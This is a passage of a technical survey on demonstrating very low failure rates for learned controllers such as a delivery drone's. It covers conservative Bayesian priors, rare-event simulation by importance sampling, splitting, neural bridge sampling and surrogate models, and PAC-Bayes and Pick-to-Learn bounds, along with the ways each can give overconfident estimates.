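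Reusing a prior in the opposite direction can lead to a false approval. Putting the 10% at p = 0.01 gives a more optimistic result than putting it just above 0.001, even though 0.01 is the higher failure rate, because 100 clean landings make a failure rate of one in a hundred much less likely but barely change the odds of one in a thousand. With the 10% at 0.01, the assessor reaches 96% confidence that p is below the threshold after those 100 landings. In the true worst case, confidence is 91%, and the assessor needs 730 more landings to bring it to 95%. This mistake always errs towards optimism, because by definition no other consistent prior is more pessimistic than the worst one.

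### After a failure

Earlier work on conservative Bayesian inference dealt with equipment such as nuclear protection systems, for which assessors expect a record without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with a few failures because AI systems do fail in operation.

After one failure, the worst prior has the favourable 90% as close to zero as the assessor permits. A nearly perfect drone would almost never have produced that failure, so this placement makes the failure count most against the drone. The assessor therefore has to set a lower limit for p, perhaps from records of how often motors and propellers break. If the limit is one in a million, the drone needs about 7,660 landings with one failure, instead of 830 with none. If the limit is one in a billion, it needs about 14,560. The frequentist requirement rises only from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the assessor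 sets no limit above zero, no amount of further testing is enough, because the worst prior then puts the favourable 90% at exactly zero, and a single failure rules that value out.

So the strong prior that reduced the requirement by more than 2,000 landings increases it once a failure occurs, and the size of the increase depends on a number that few engineers would think to justify. In the road example, the method requires 79 billion miles after 43 fatalities to support a bound 20% below the human fatality rate, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

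After a failure, a developer might prefer to repair the fault, disregard the old record and start again. Salako and Muhammad recall a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume the repair achieved nothing. Starting again discards the failure as well as the successes. In the example with the uniform prior, keeping the record brings the total required after one failure to 9,229 demands, however early the failure came, whereas starting again requires another 4,602.

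### Logs that omit the kind of failure

Operational logs often record that something failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how this omission affects a conservative assessment. Their example is a vehicle's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor has 90% prior confidence that the monitor meets a very strict goal, about one failure in 10 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence afterwards.

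As long as nothing fails, the missing detail makes no difference. After a single failure, the results separate widely:

- If the log omits the kind of failure, about 10 billion further clean decisions restore the lost confidence, even after a very long earlier record.
- If the log gives the kind, and the assessor can defend a tiny lower limit on the probability of each kind, the number can be a thousand times larger.
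- If the log gives the kind, and the assessor can defend a limit only on the two probabilities combined, no number is enough.

A more detailed failure log can reduce confidence because it allows a more pessimistic reading of the prior evidence. Suppose the log shows that the monitor missed a danger. The prior evidence may be compatible with the assumption that good monitors fail only by intervening needlessly. Under that assumption, the miss proves that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred cannot draw that conclusion, and so ends up more confident than the full facts would allow. The assessor's estimate is therefore conservative only with respect to the data used in the calculation.

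The largest effect, a factor of a thousand, arises when the claimed bound is within about 1% of the design goal, where every requirement is very large. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and do not translate them into risk for a whole vehicle. The effect is smaller for the drone, whose threshold is ten times its goal. Suppose a failed landing is either too hard or off target, and the assessor can defend a lower limit of one in two million on the probability of each. One failure then raises the requirement to about 9,270 landings if the log records its kind, compared with 7,660 if it doesn't. But without a separate lower limit for each kind, the drone, like the monitor, can never regain approval.

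Where the detail has been lost for good, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor calculate the worst-case confidence for every way the failures could have divided into kinds, and report the lowest. For two failures, that means three calculations. If the lowest is zero, the assessor knows that the missing labels matter and that it would be worth paying somebody to recover them.

All the formulas so far also assume that landings do not influence one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor hold some doubt about this. A long run without failures may then mean that the drone is safe, or that its failures come in clusters and the tests fell between clusters. As the run grows, the worst-case confidence rises at first but can later fall, because a very long run without failures is more likely if failures cluster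 than if they occur independently with a small but nonzero probability. Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor needs a certain level of confidence before testing begins, since otherwise even favourable results will eventually count against the system.

### What could justify 90%?

The method replaces the difficult question of whether p is below 0.001 with another difficult question, whether the assessor can justifiably be 90% sure, before any test landings, that p is below 0.0001. For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified to the same standard, that turned out after long service to be free of dangerous faults. The assessor would then lower that share somewhat to allow for doubts about the records.

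Even for conventional software, the link between careful development and rare failure needs evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats it as a hypothesis and proposes experiments to test whether following development standards justifies confidence that software has no faults. It also distinguishes between two possible effects of more thorough checking, which might support a lower failure probability or greater confidence in the same one. The formula above uses the second idea, with ε fixed and θ rising as the evidence improves.

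The difficulty is greater for a learned component because engineers cannot trace its behaviour to a design and check that design against the requirements. Zhao and colleagues therefore draw the confidence instead from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by established methods. On the drone, the 90% could then be confidence in the monitor that aborts a bad descent.

This seems the most promising answer, but it covers only dangers the monitor can detect and has time to prevent. If the monitor and the controller rely on the same faulty altimeter, verifying the monitor's software does not help. The monitor's success rate also depends on which situations the controller gets the drone into. As Zhao and colleagues note, that mix changes as the learned part changes, so confidence in the monitor gained with one version does not automatically carry over to the next.

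Zhao and colleagues advise against basing a safety claim directly on a falling rate of human interventions. Test drivers take over from autonomous vehicles far more often than those vehicles crash, so there is plenty of data and the trend is easy to fit. But drivers sometimes take over needlessly, sometimes miss a danger, and may grow less alert as the vehicle improves. A downward trend also doesn't guarantee that the latest update was an improvement. Zhao and colleagues would accept a forecast from such data as a prior if earlier forecasts made with "99% confidence" had been right about 99% of the time, but researchers have rarely checked forecasts at that level.

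Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. Salako and Muhammad point to structured interviews, in which experts review test results, robustness analyses and experience with comparable systems, and then state how surprised they would be by various outcomes. The nuclear industry has used such formal procedures for quantities that nobody could measure adequately. They are meant to make the judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias, not to find a correct value of θ.

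The number might also come from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method for building such arguments and assigning confidence to them. In its example from nuclear testing, the argument includes both the confidence in a failure probability and the soundness of the test procedure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an argument about the misuse of advanced AI models for cyberattacks. According to the paper, the method should allow useful comparisons between arguments even if it cannot deliver an absolute probability, but it is unclear whether the resulting numbers are worth the effort. A comparison would not be enough for the drone, because the formula needs a specific value for θ.

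The most direct evidence is a developer's record with earlier controllers, but it takes many landings to build. Suppose eight earlier controllers of the same type all met the goal of 0.0001. With a uniform prior on the share of good controllers, the probability that the ninth also meets it is 9/10. But showing at 95% confidence that a single controller meets that goal takes about 30,000 landings without a failure, so the full record requires about 240,000. An established operator with a hundred drones in service could collect them in under two months. A new company has no such record, and an assessor who still assigns a 90% probability that its controller meets the goal is accepting a claim ten times stricter than the threshold without the landings to support it.

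Even the established operator has to argue that the ninth controller resembles the other eight, although its network may have a different structure and training data. Reasonable experts will disagree about how much weight to give the record. If their values of θ range from 60% to 90%, the required number of clean landings falls from about 2,820 to 830. An authority that wants its approval to hold for every value in that range must require 2,820, only 175 fewer than it would require without the prior evidence.

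## Can simulation measure very rare failures reliably?

Prior evidence saves few landings, but engineers can simulate the landings instead. At one second per run, a single computer completes the drone's 2,995 landings in 50 minutes. If the simulator behaves exactly like the real drone, which is a separate question, and the engineers know the operating distribution, the simulated landings support the same bound as real ones. Plain simulation is then enough for a threshold of 0.001. A bound of 10⁻⁸, which is closer to what people expect of cars and aircraft, takes 300 million runs without a failure, or nine and a half years on that computer. Several methods are meant to estimate such small probabilities from a few thousand runs, but their reliability depends on what they assume about which conditions cause failures.

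### Why plain simulation is slow

An estimate of a tiny probability can be very close to the truth and still be useless. If p is 0.00005, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.00005. Statisticians therefore use the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p. In plain simulation, which draws situations from the operating distribution and counts failures, each outcome has variance p(1 − p), so after n runs

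relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

If a controller fails with probability p per run, the expected number of failures in n runs is np. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. That is a million runs if p is 0.0001 and 10 billion if p is 10⁻⁸. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of runs needed does grow in proportion to 1/p, not just an upper bound on that number. When np is close to zero, the simulation almost certainly produces no failures, so the estimate of p is zero. In a 2025 talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief recalled running simulations for about a month to compare computer-vision models that were 99.99% accurate.

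### Simulating the dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often and reweights the results. Let g(x) be the probability density of situation x in operation and q(x) its density in the simulation. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1{xᵢ fails} × g(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where the indicator is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio g/q is the weight. If the simulation produces some kind of gust 100 times as often as it occurs in operation, each failure in such a gust counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can occur in operation.

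Suppose one number x describes the crosswind during a landing, x follows a standard normal distribution, and the drone fails when x is above 4. The failure probability p is then 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the engineers instead centre the distribution on 4, about half the runs fail. They weight each failure by e^(8 − 4x) and need about 450 runs for the same relative error, which is fewer by a factor of about 7,000.

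The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in operation. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires already knowing p, so practical methods approach it in steps. The cross-entropy method starts from a more common event, such as a landing that drifts halfway to the limit. It fits a distribution from a chosen family to the runs in which that event occurred, samples from the fitted distribution, and repeats this with stricter events until it reaches failures. The result depends on the chosen family and on which failures the early runs happened to approach.

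### A confident estimate that is eight times too low

Now suppose that the drone also fails when x is below −3.5, because it copes less well with wind from the other side. The engineers know only about the failures above 4 and leave their sampler centred there. After 10,000 runs, it estimates a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an apparent relative error of 2%. The true probability is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than eight times as high. If the design goal was 0.0001, the drone's true failure probability is more than twice the goal, but the simulation appears to show that it is well below it.

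| How the 10,000 situations are drawn | Typical estimate | Apparent relative error | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the operating distribution | 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 60% | 62% |
| Centred on 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% | about 94,000 times p |
| Half centred on 4, half on −3.5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The apparent error is so small because the engineers calculate it from the same runs that missed the failures, and more runs of the same kind would shrink it further without correcting the estimate. A draw centred on 4 falls below −3.5 about once in 31 trillion runs, and its weight then averages about 7 billion. These rare draws make the estimate unbiased in theory, but any experiment of practical size will almost certainly miss them and produce an estimate that is too low.

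Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. They let failure occur above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and centre the sampler on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone and the error calculated from the data stays modest, unless the number of runs also grows exponentially.

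Automated methods can fail in the same way. In a two-dimensional test problem with two failure regions, Arief and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution. It found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while the relative error it reported was mostly under 5%. A mixture of two normals worked well, but the user of a black box does not know that two is the right number. Their longer paper includes a harder problem in five dimensions, where failure occurs at any point far enough from the centre. Cross-entropy estimates were too low even with mixtures of 75 normals, and the reported errors were again too small to indicate the problem.

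In the drone example, plain simulation would probably have shown the engineers that they were sampling the wrong region. Ten thousand runs from the operating distribution have a 90% chance of including at least one failure below −3.5, although they would give a poor estimate of p.

### Reaching failure by stages

Splitting methods do not need a sampling distribution chosen in advance. They need a score s(x) for each run that shows how close it came to failing, such as the distance between the drone and the edge of its landing area. Engineers set a series of levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K, the last of which is failure itself, and use the identity

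p = P(s ≤ L₁) × P(s ≤ L₂ | s ≤ L₁) × … × P(s ≤ L_K | s ≤ L_{K−1})

A probability of one in a million can be written as a product of six factors of one tenth, each of which is easy to estimate. The engineers simulate a batch of landings, keep the worst tenth and copy them. They then vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that makes a landing safer than the safest one they kept, until they have a full batch again. The next level starts from this batch. If the copies became fully independent, about 5,400 landings per level, or some 32,000 in all, would give a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation would need 100 million for the same error. Running several rounds of variation per level requires more simulations, but still far fewer than plain simulation.

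The guarantee is weaker because the copies are not fully independent. Arief and colleagues summarise the mathematical proofs about adaptive splitting, in which the levels are set during the run. The estimate is unbiased and approximately normal in large samples, and the method is almost optimal if users can sample directly from each conditional distribution. Practical methods use random variation instead, and Arief and colleagues know of no proof of efficiency that covers it. In their two-dimensional problem, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The method also relies on near misses to lead towards failures. Suppose some landings fail because of an altimeter fault, but milder faults have no effect on the score. Hardly any landings with an altimeter fault will be in the worst tenth at the early levels, so the later batches may contain none of them.

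Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels with gradual ones. If failure means that the score is at or below c, stage k samples from a density proportional to

g(x) × exp(−βₖ max(s(x) − c, 0))

The method leaves the operating density of failures unchanged and reduces the density of safe runs, more so the further they were from failing. The parameter β sets the strength of this reduction. It starts at zero, which gives the operating distribution, and as it rises the samples move towards the failures. The method varies each situation using the gradient of the score, so it needs a simulator that supplies gradients or a second model that approximates them.

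The failure probability is then the product of the ratios between successive stages' total weights, multiplied by the share of the last batch that fails. Bridge sampling estimates each ratio by comparing the two stages' batches with a density that lies between them, and it is accurate when the stages overlap. To improve the overlap, a neural network learns an invertible transformation at each stage that makes the samples look like draws from a standard normal distribution, and therefore like each other.

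Sinha and colleagues prove that the mean squared relative error is at most about 2KD/N, where K is the number of stages, N is the number of samples in each, and D bounds how poorly neighbouring stages overlap. K grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the failure probability, so the total number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as (log p)². Going from p = 10⁻⁵ to p = 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies that number by 4, compared with 100,000 for plain simulation.

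The proof holds in the limit of very many samples and of random variation long enough to mix the batch thoroughly. A thoroughly mixed batch contains every failure region in its correct proportion, but a tester can't be sure that a real batch does, so the theorem does not protect against a missed region. Sinha and colleagues point out that users can estimate every quantity in the error formula from a single run of the method, but those estimates come from the same samples and would miss whatever the samples missed.

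The experiments are more reassuring, because most of them include a reliable answer to compare with. Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000, repeated each experiment ten times, and used up to 50 million plain simulation runs to establish the true probability. In one problem, a rocket had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, in gusts described by 100 numbers. Its failure probability was 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The root-mean-square error was 10% for neural bridge sampling, 18% for splitting and 105% for plain simulation. Only neural bridge sampling could show with confidence that the rocket's failure probability exceeded a target of 10⁻⁵.

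In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested a neural network controller that drives a car out of a valley. Other researchers had formally verified the controller for a range of starting positions with the car at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and found a failure probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The failures lay in a thin, sharply curved region, and here splitting did worse than plain simulation, with a typical error of 74% compared with 49%. Neural bridge sampling had a typical error of 31%.

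They also compared two learned controllers for a racing game with almost identical average scores, 903 and 899. The chance of a disastrous run, with a score of 150 or less, was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for one and 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ for the other, a difference that plain simulation with the same budget could not detect. These results are useful to engineers choosing between designs. But all the probabilities were large enough to check with a few million or tens of millions of plain runs. Nobody can check an estimate of 10⁻¹² this way, and the method's record at 10⁻⁵ is only indirect evidence of its accuracy there.

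### What no sampler can do without an assumption

In general, no sampler is guaranteed to find every region where a controller fails. Suppose the situations the drone can meet are divided into 1,000 groups, each with an operating probability of 0.001. However a sampler distributes its runs, at least one group gets no more than a thousandth of them. If a controller fails in that group and nowhere else, its failure probability is p = 0.001, and n runs will miss its failures with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. Catching them with 95% probability takes 2,995 runs, the same as in plain simulation. A sampler that never visits the same group twice still needs 950.

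The argument fails if something about the other groups reveals which one is dangerous. A method that needs far fewer than 1/t runs must therefore assume that near misses indicate where failures lie, that the failure region has a certain shape, or that controllers behave alike in similar situations. The assumption may well be true of a particular drone, but the runs cannot establish it.

### An upper bound from the shape of the failure set

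The method of Arief and colleagues, Deep-PrAE, states its assumption openly and uses it to produce an upper bound. It builds on the idea of an efficiency certificate. An estimator has such a certificate if

P(|p̂ − p| > εp) ≤ δ

for a number of runs that grows only as a power of log(1/p). When p falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, log(1/p) merely doubles, whereas plain simulation needs 10,000 times as many runs. The certificate limits how fast the cost grows, and does not by itself say how many runs a particular system needs.

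For normally distributed inputs, a sampler can earn the certificate by covering all the dominating points. These are the most likely failures in their own parts of the failure set. If the inputs have mean λ and covariance matrix Σ, then for every failure x there must be a dominating point a such that

(a − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

This means that x lies on the far side of a plane through a, where no point is more probable than a. The crosswind example has two dominating points, 4 and −3.5, and the sampler that splits its runs between them is accurate. The sampler centred on 4 alone omits −3.5 and so loses its certificate. For a black box, the difficulty is finding all the dominating points without knowing where the failures are.

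Deep-PrAE solves this by assuming that the failure set is orthogonally monotone: if a situation causes a failure, any situation that is at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. Suppose that gust strength and altimeter error describe a landing, and that the drone lands safely with a gust of 6 metres per second and an altimeter error of 20 centimetres. It must then also land safely in every weaker gust with every smaller error. One safe run clears a whole rectangle of situations. The method proceeds as follows:

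1. The engineers simulate a first batch of situations, using any sampler that produces plenty of failures, and record which runs fail.
2. They form the union of all the rectangles that the safe runs clear. Every failure must lie outside it.
3. They train a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, then make it more cautious until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared area. The rest is an outer approximation, a set that contains every failure and some safe situations too.
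4. An optimisation program finds the most likely point in the outer approximation, removes the part which that point covers, and repeats the search until nothing is left. This gives all the dominating points of the learned set.
5. They sample around those points and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole learned set.

The last step needs no further simulation of the drone, because the network classifies each sampled situation as inside or outside the set. Since the set contains every failure, its probability is at least p. The estimate falls below (1 − ε)p with probability at most δ, but it may be well above p. Arief and colleagues call this guarantee a relaxed certificate. A poorly trained network loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The only deployment mistake an overestimate can cause is rejecting a controller that is safe enough to deploy.

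The main experiment by Arief and colleagues simulates a car following another car for 60 seconds. The driver in front changes acceleration by a random amount every four seconds, so 15 normally distributed numbers describe a run. Plain simulation produced no crashes with 10,000 runs at any setting tested. At the setting with the weakest brakes, Deep-PrAE found 42 dominating points. A simpler version, which uses the cleared rectangles directly instead of training a network, found 5,644, took four times as long to find them and gave much looser bounds. Arief and colleagues estimate that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

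Nobody knows the true crash probability in this experiment. Arief and colleagues infer that splitting and the simplest cross-entropy method underestimated it, because other methods gave higher estimates, and even those could be too low. The evidence that the upper bounds are valid comes from test problems with known answers. On a ten-step random walk, for instance, Arief and colleagues report valid bounds of up to 2.5 times the true probability.

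The guarantee also depends on three assumptions that a user would have to defend. The engineers must know the distribution of the inputs. That distribution must have light tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, which excludes gusts whose probability falls only as a power of their speed. The failure set must also be monotone. For the car, Arief and colleagues support this last assumption with plots that vary two of the 15 inputs and hold the rest fixed. The plots cover the ten pairs among the first five inputs, out of 105 possible pairs. In the conference paper, they describe the task as "close to being" monotonic and offer no guarantee for tasks that are not monotone.

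The car also used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration from speed and distance, rather than a learned controller. A learned controller may well fail in a moderate gust and handle a stronger one, perhaps because its training included more strong gusts. The drone's safety monitor can have the same effect. In a strong gust, it aborts the descent and the drone climbs away safely, but in a moderate one, the drone drifts almost to the monitor's limit and lands badly. If these bad landings occur when the crosswind x is between 2 and 2.1, they make up about 0.5% of all landings, five times the threshold. But one safe run at x = 3 would lead Deep-PrAE to treat everything between 0 and 3 as safe, so its "upper bound" would omit all of these bad landings. A thousand plain runs would almost certainly have found some.

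In his talk, Arief (2025) added that the outer approximation becomes loose when many numbers describe a situation, and that it may be hard to guarantee at all. He recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when the user needs an accurate estimate.

### Replacing the simulator with a prediction

Surrogate methods use a small number of simulations to train a fast model that predicts which situations cause failures, then calculate the failure probability from the model. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted chance of failure and a measure of uncertainty for every situation. In each round, the method picks three new situations to simulate: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure,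 and one drawn at random from the predicted failure region. All three choices favour situations that are likely in operation. After the last round, for a system with two inputs and fixed behaviour, the method lays a 500 by 500 grid over the inputs and adds up the operating probability of the points where the model predicts failure.

Moss and colleagues tested this on three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 simulator calls, the estimates were within 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% of the truth. When the same model learned from situations drawn uniformly at random from the input range, the errors were 26%, 17% and 5%. A model can be accurate overall and still estimate the failure probability badly. On one problem, a model trained on situations spread out by another standard method classified 99.2% of the grid correctly, but its estimate was wrong by 45%. The misclassified points made up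 a small part of the grid but a large part of the probability of failure.

The method can also miss a failure region. Moss and colleagues reran an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, using only 90 simulator calls and switching off parts of the method in some runs. The error was about 4% with all three ways of choosing situations to simulate and 25% without the search in uncertain areas. It rose to 94% when the method only refined known boundaries, because it then concentrated on one region.

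Their practical case was a neural network that detects runways in camera images, tested in a flight simulator. They described each approach by its distance to the runway and angle of descent, and counted a failure when the network did not detect the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 runs, where plain simulation would have found about 6, and estimated the failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³. The estimate had levelled off after just over 400 runs. The paper states that the work was supplementing the traditional procedures for aviation software in the process of certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two of the four authors worked for Xwing, which funded the work, so the statement shows that a developer was using the method but does not show that the FAA had accepted its figures.

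The accuracy on the artificial problems shows that a Gaussian process can learn three simple shapes in two dimensions, but it does not establish that the estimate for the runway detector is accurate. The detector may fail in small regions that the model smoothed over, and a stable estimate shows only that the latest runs no longer change the model. No theorem limits the difference between the model's prediction and the detector's behaviour, and the method reports no confidence interval for systems with fixed behaviour. Plain simulation could have checked the estimate with fairly little computation. At a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, about 17,000 plain runs give a relative error of 10%, with no assumption about the shape of the failure region.

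Such a check takes more computation for rarer failures, as does the method itself when there are more inputs. A grid with 500 points per input would need about 3 × 10⁴⁰ points for the 15 inputs of the car-following problem. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the grid may not scale and suggest adaptive importance sampling instead, which brings back the risk of a badly placed sampler.

### Recent attempts to find the missing regions

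Much of the work since 2025 has tried to make samplers cover several failure regions at once. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) observe that an improved cross-entropy method becomes slow and unstable when failures are extremely rare and lie in several regions. One cause is its light-tailed sampling distribution, which rarely produces situations far from those it already samples. Their version adds a heavy-tailed component that keeps producing distant situations, and reduces that component's share as the search goes on. It also starts with about 20 components and removes the redundant ones, so the user does not have to guess the number of failure regions. They report faster convergence and more accurate estimates than the earlier method on a range of test problems. This evidence is experimental, and the method can still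 miss a failure region that the heavy-tailed component does not reach before its share shrinks.

Searching in a different space can also help. When two failure regions lie far apart, an ordinary sampler may waste many runs in the safe region between them. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) learns an invertible transformation, like the one in neural bridge sampling, and searches in the transformed space, where samples match the two failure regions more closely. Its tests include simulated racing cars and a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with adaptive importance sampling for systems with several kinds of failure.

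The same problem arises with language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often they produce rare outputs, uses "under-coverage" for a sampler that gives too little probability to some of the ways a rare event can happen. Its warning applies equally to the drone. A sampler can produce many more failures than before and still give a worse estimate, because a few failures that it rarely samples carry very large weights.

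Finding failures in simulation does not establish how often they occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports what it calls the first use of two learned search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. Earlier demonstrations had used simpler academic planners such as the Intelligent Driver Model. The methods found failures where plain simulation found none, and a statistical analysis then grouped them into typical patterns that engineers can reproduce and repair. However, these results put no upper limit on the failures that remain. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* notes that methods that search for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

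Engineers who cannot defend an assumption about the failure region can limit the error by drawing some of their runs from the operating distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from there, no weight can exceed 10, so a failure in a neglected region no longer receives a weight in the billions. These plain runs also give a valid bound on the probability of failures the sampler may have missed. In the crosswind example, 1,000 plain runs would give a bound no tighter than 0.003 on the probability of the unknown failures if none appeared, and would have a 21% chance of catching at least one failure below −3.5. About 12,900 plain runs would raise that chance to 95%.

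To support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the engineers would again need 300 million plain runs. A thousand computers would finish them in three and a half days if each run took a second, or in nearly seven months if each took a minute, as some runs of the racing game did.

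## Can the data that trained or tuned the controller certify it?

The tests described so far use landings that were not used to train or tune the controller. A developer usually also has many recorded landings that were, and would like to count them too. They can't count in the same way, because the controller was selected for doing well on them. For example, a controller could store the right response to each of 3,000 recorded gusts and not respond to any other gust. It would have a perfect training record but could fail every new landing.

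Ordinary selection causes a milder version of the same effect. Suppose training compares a million candidate controllers on 2,995 recorded conditions, and every candidate has p = 0.002, twice the threshold. Each has a 0.25% chance of no failures, so about 2,500 will have none, and training picks one of those. The Bonferroni correction would account for this by requiring about 16,800 conditions without a failure instead of 2,995. But a small neural network with 10,000 32-bit weights has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the same correction then requires about 222 million conditions. A usable bound has to give less weight to controllers that training could have produced but was never likely to.

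### A bound for a randomised controller

The Bonferroni correction gives every candidate an equal share of the permitted error. A developer could instead give larger shares to the candidates that seem promising before any data arrive. PAC-Bayes theory generalises this idea, and Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots that have to work in new environments. Before training, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over controllers, for example a normal distribution over the weights of a network. Training produces another distribution, Q, concentrated on controllers that did well, and the robot draws its controller from Q at random. A standard theorem by McAllester states that, with confidence 1 − α and for every Q at once,

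average failure rate of Q ≤ average failure share of Q in training + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/α)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training conditions, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from P. If P is spread evenly over 10,000 controllers and training settles on one, the divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If training only narrows the choice to a tenth of them, the divergence is about 2.3. Because the bound holds for every Q, the developer can train by minimising the right-hand side, as Majumdar and colleagues do. They tested this on obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and on a small Parrot Swing drone flying among obstacles.

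P is often called a prior, but it differs from the priors used in Bayesian assessment. A badly chosen P makes the bound loose but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the developer chose P without looking at the data.

The bound covers the average failure rate over the family Q. If that average is 0.001, a tenth of the controllers could fail one landing in a hundred, provided the others never fail. A drone that draws a new controller before each landing has the average failure rate, but a manufacturer that draws one controller for its whole fleet may get one that fails more often. Other PAC-Bayes theorems cover a single draw, and their confidence level also accounts for the randomness of that draw.

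*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applies a single-draw PAC-Bayes theorem in a comparison on a simple linear system. The controller had two adjustable numbers with 100 possible values each, and a run failed if its cost exceeded a set limit. With 128 recorded disturbance sequences, the bound on the failure rate averaged 35.3%, about twice the average true rate of 17.9%.

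Certifying much lower failure rates takes far more data. McAllester's bound has the same square root as Hoeffding's inequality, so a bound of 0.001 would take about 5.7 million failure-free conditions even if training had not moved Q. A sharper version of the theorem reduces this to about 8,200 conditions, or about 110,000 if the divergence is 100.

These theorems also assume that operation resembles training and that the cost has a known maximum. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, remove both assumptions. They let the distribution of disturbances shift by up to a distance ρ, roughly the average amount by which each disturbance would have to change, and bound the average cost under the worst such shift:

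worst average cost of Q ≤ average over Q of (training cost + ρL) + √[2σ²(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/α)) / (n − 1)]

L limits how fast a controller's cost can rise as the disturbance changes, and σ² (averaged over Q) limits how widely the cost varies, so a sensitive controller gets a larger penalty. But the engineers have to choose ρ and justify L and σ. Herceg and Antunes calculate both L and σ for linear systems, using either the covariance of normally distributed disturbances or a hard limit on the size of the disturbances.

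In their example, the ordinary bound was too low at every sample size once the disturbances shifted, while the robust bound held. They chose a shift within ρ, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not show how an engineer would find the right ρ. The bound also concerns average cost and does not transfer directly to failed landings. A landing changes from safe to failed as soon as the touchdown point crosses a line, so a cost that counts failures has no finite L.

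### Counting the conditions that determine the controller

The scenario approach bounds a design's failure rate using the number of data points that determine the design. The bound is lower when fewer points do so. Suppose an operator wants to reserve the narrowest strip of ground that contains all n recorded touchdown points. The two outermost points determine the strip, and deleting any of the others would leave it unchanged. The others therefore work almost like a test set, even though the operator used them to design the strip.

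A neural network trained in the usual way depends at least slightly on every data point, so this reasoning does not apply to it. Paccagnan and colleagues get round the problem with a procedure, Pick-to-Learn, that can be wrapped around any training method:

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set, and try the controller in all n recorded conditions.
2. Move the condition with the worst failure into the training set.
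3. Retrain on the training set alone, and try the new controller in all the remaining conditions.
4. Repeat until the controller succeeds in every condition outside the training set.

If the training set ends up with d conditions, then with confidence 1 − α the failure probability is at most the value of ε above d/n that solves

nε × P(X = d) = α × P(X > d)

where X is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability ε. The theorem needs independent conditions from one distribution but no knowledge of that distribution, and it holds for whatever training method the developer chooses. It covers the one controller that the procedure returns.

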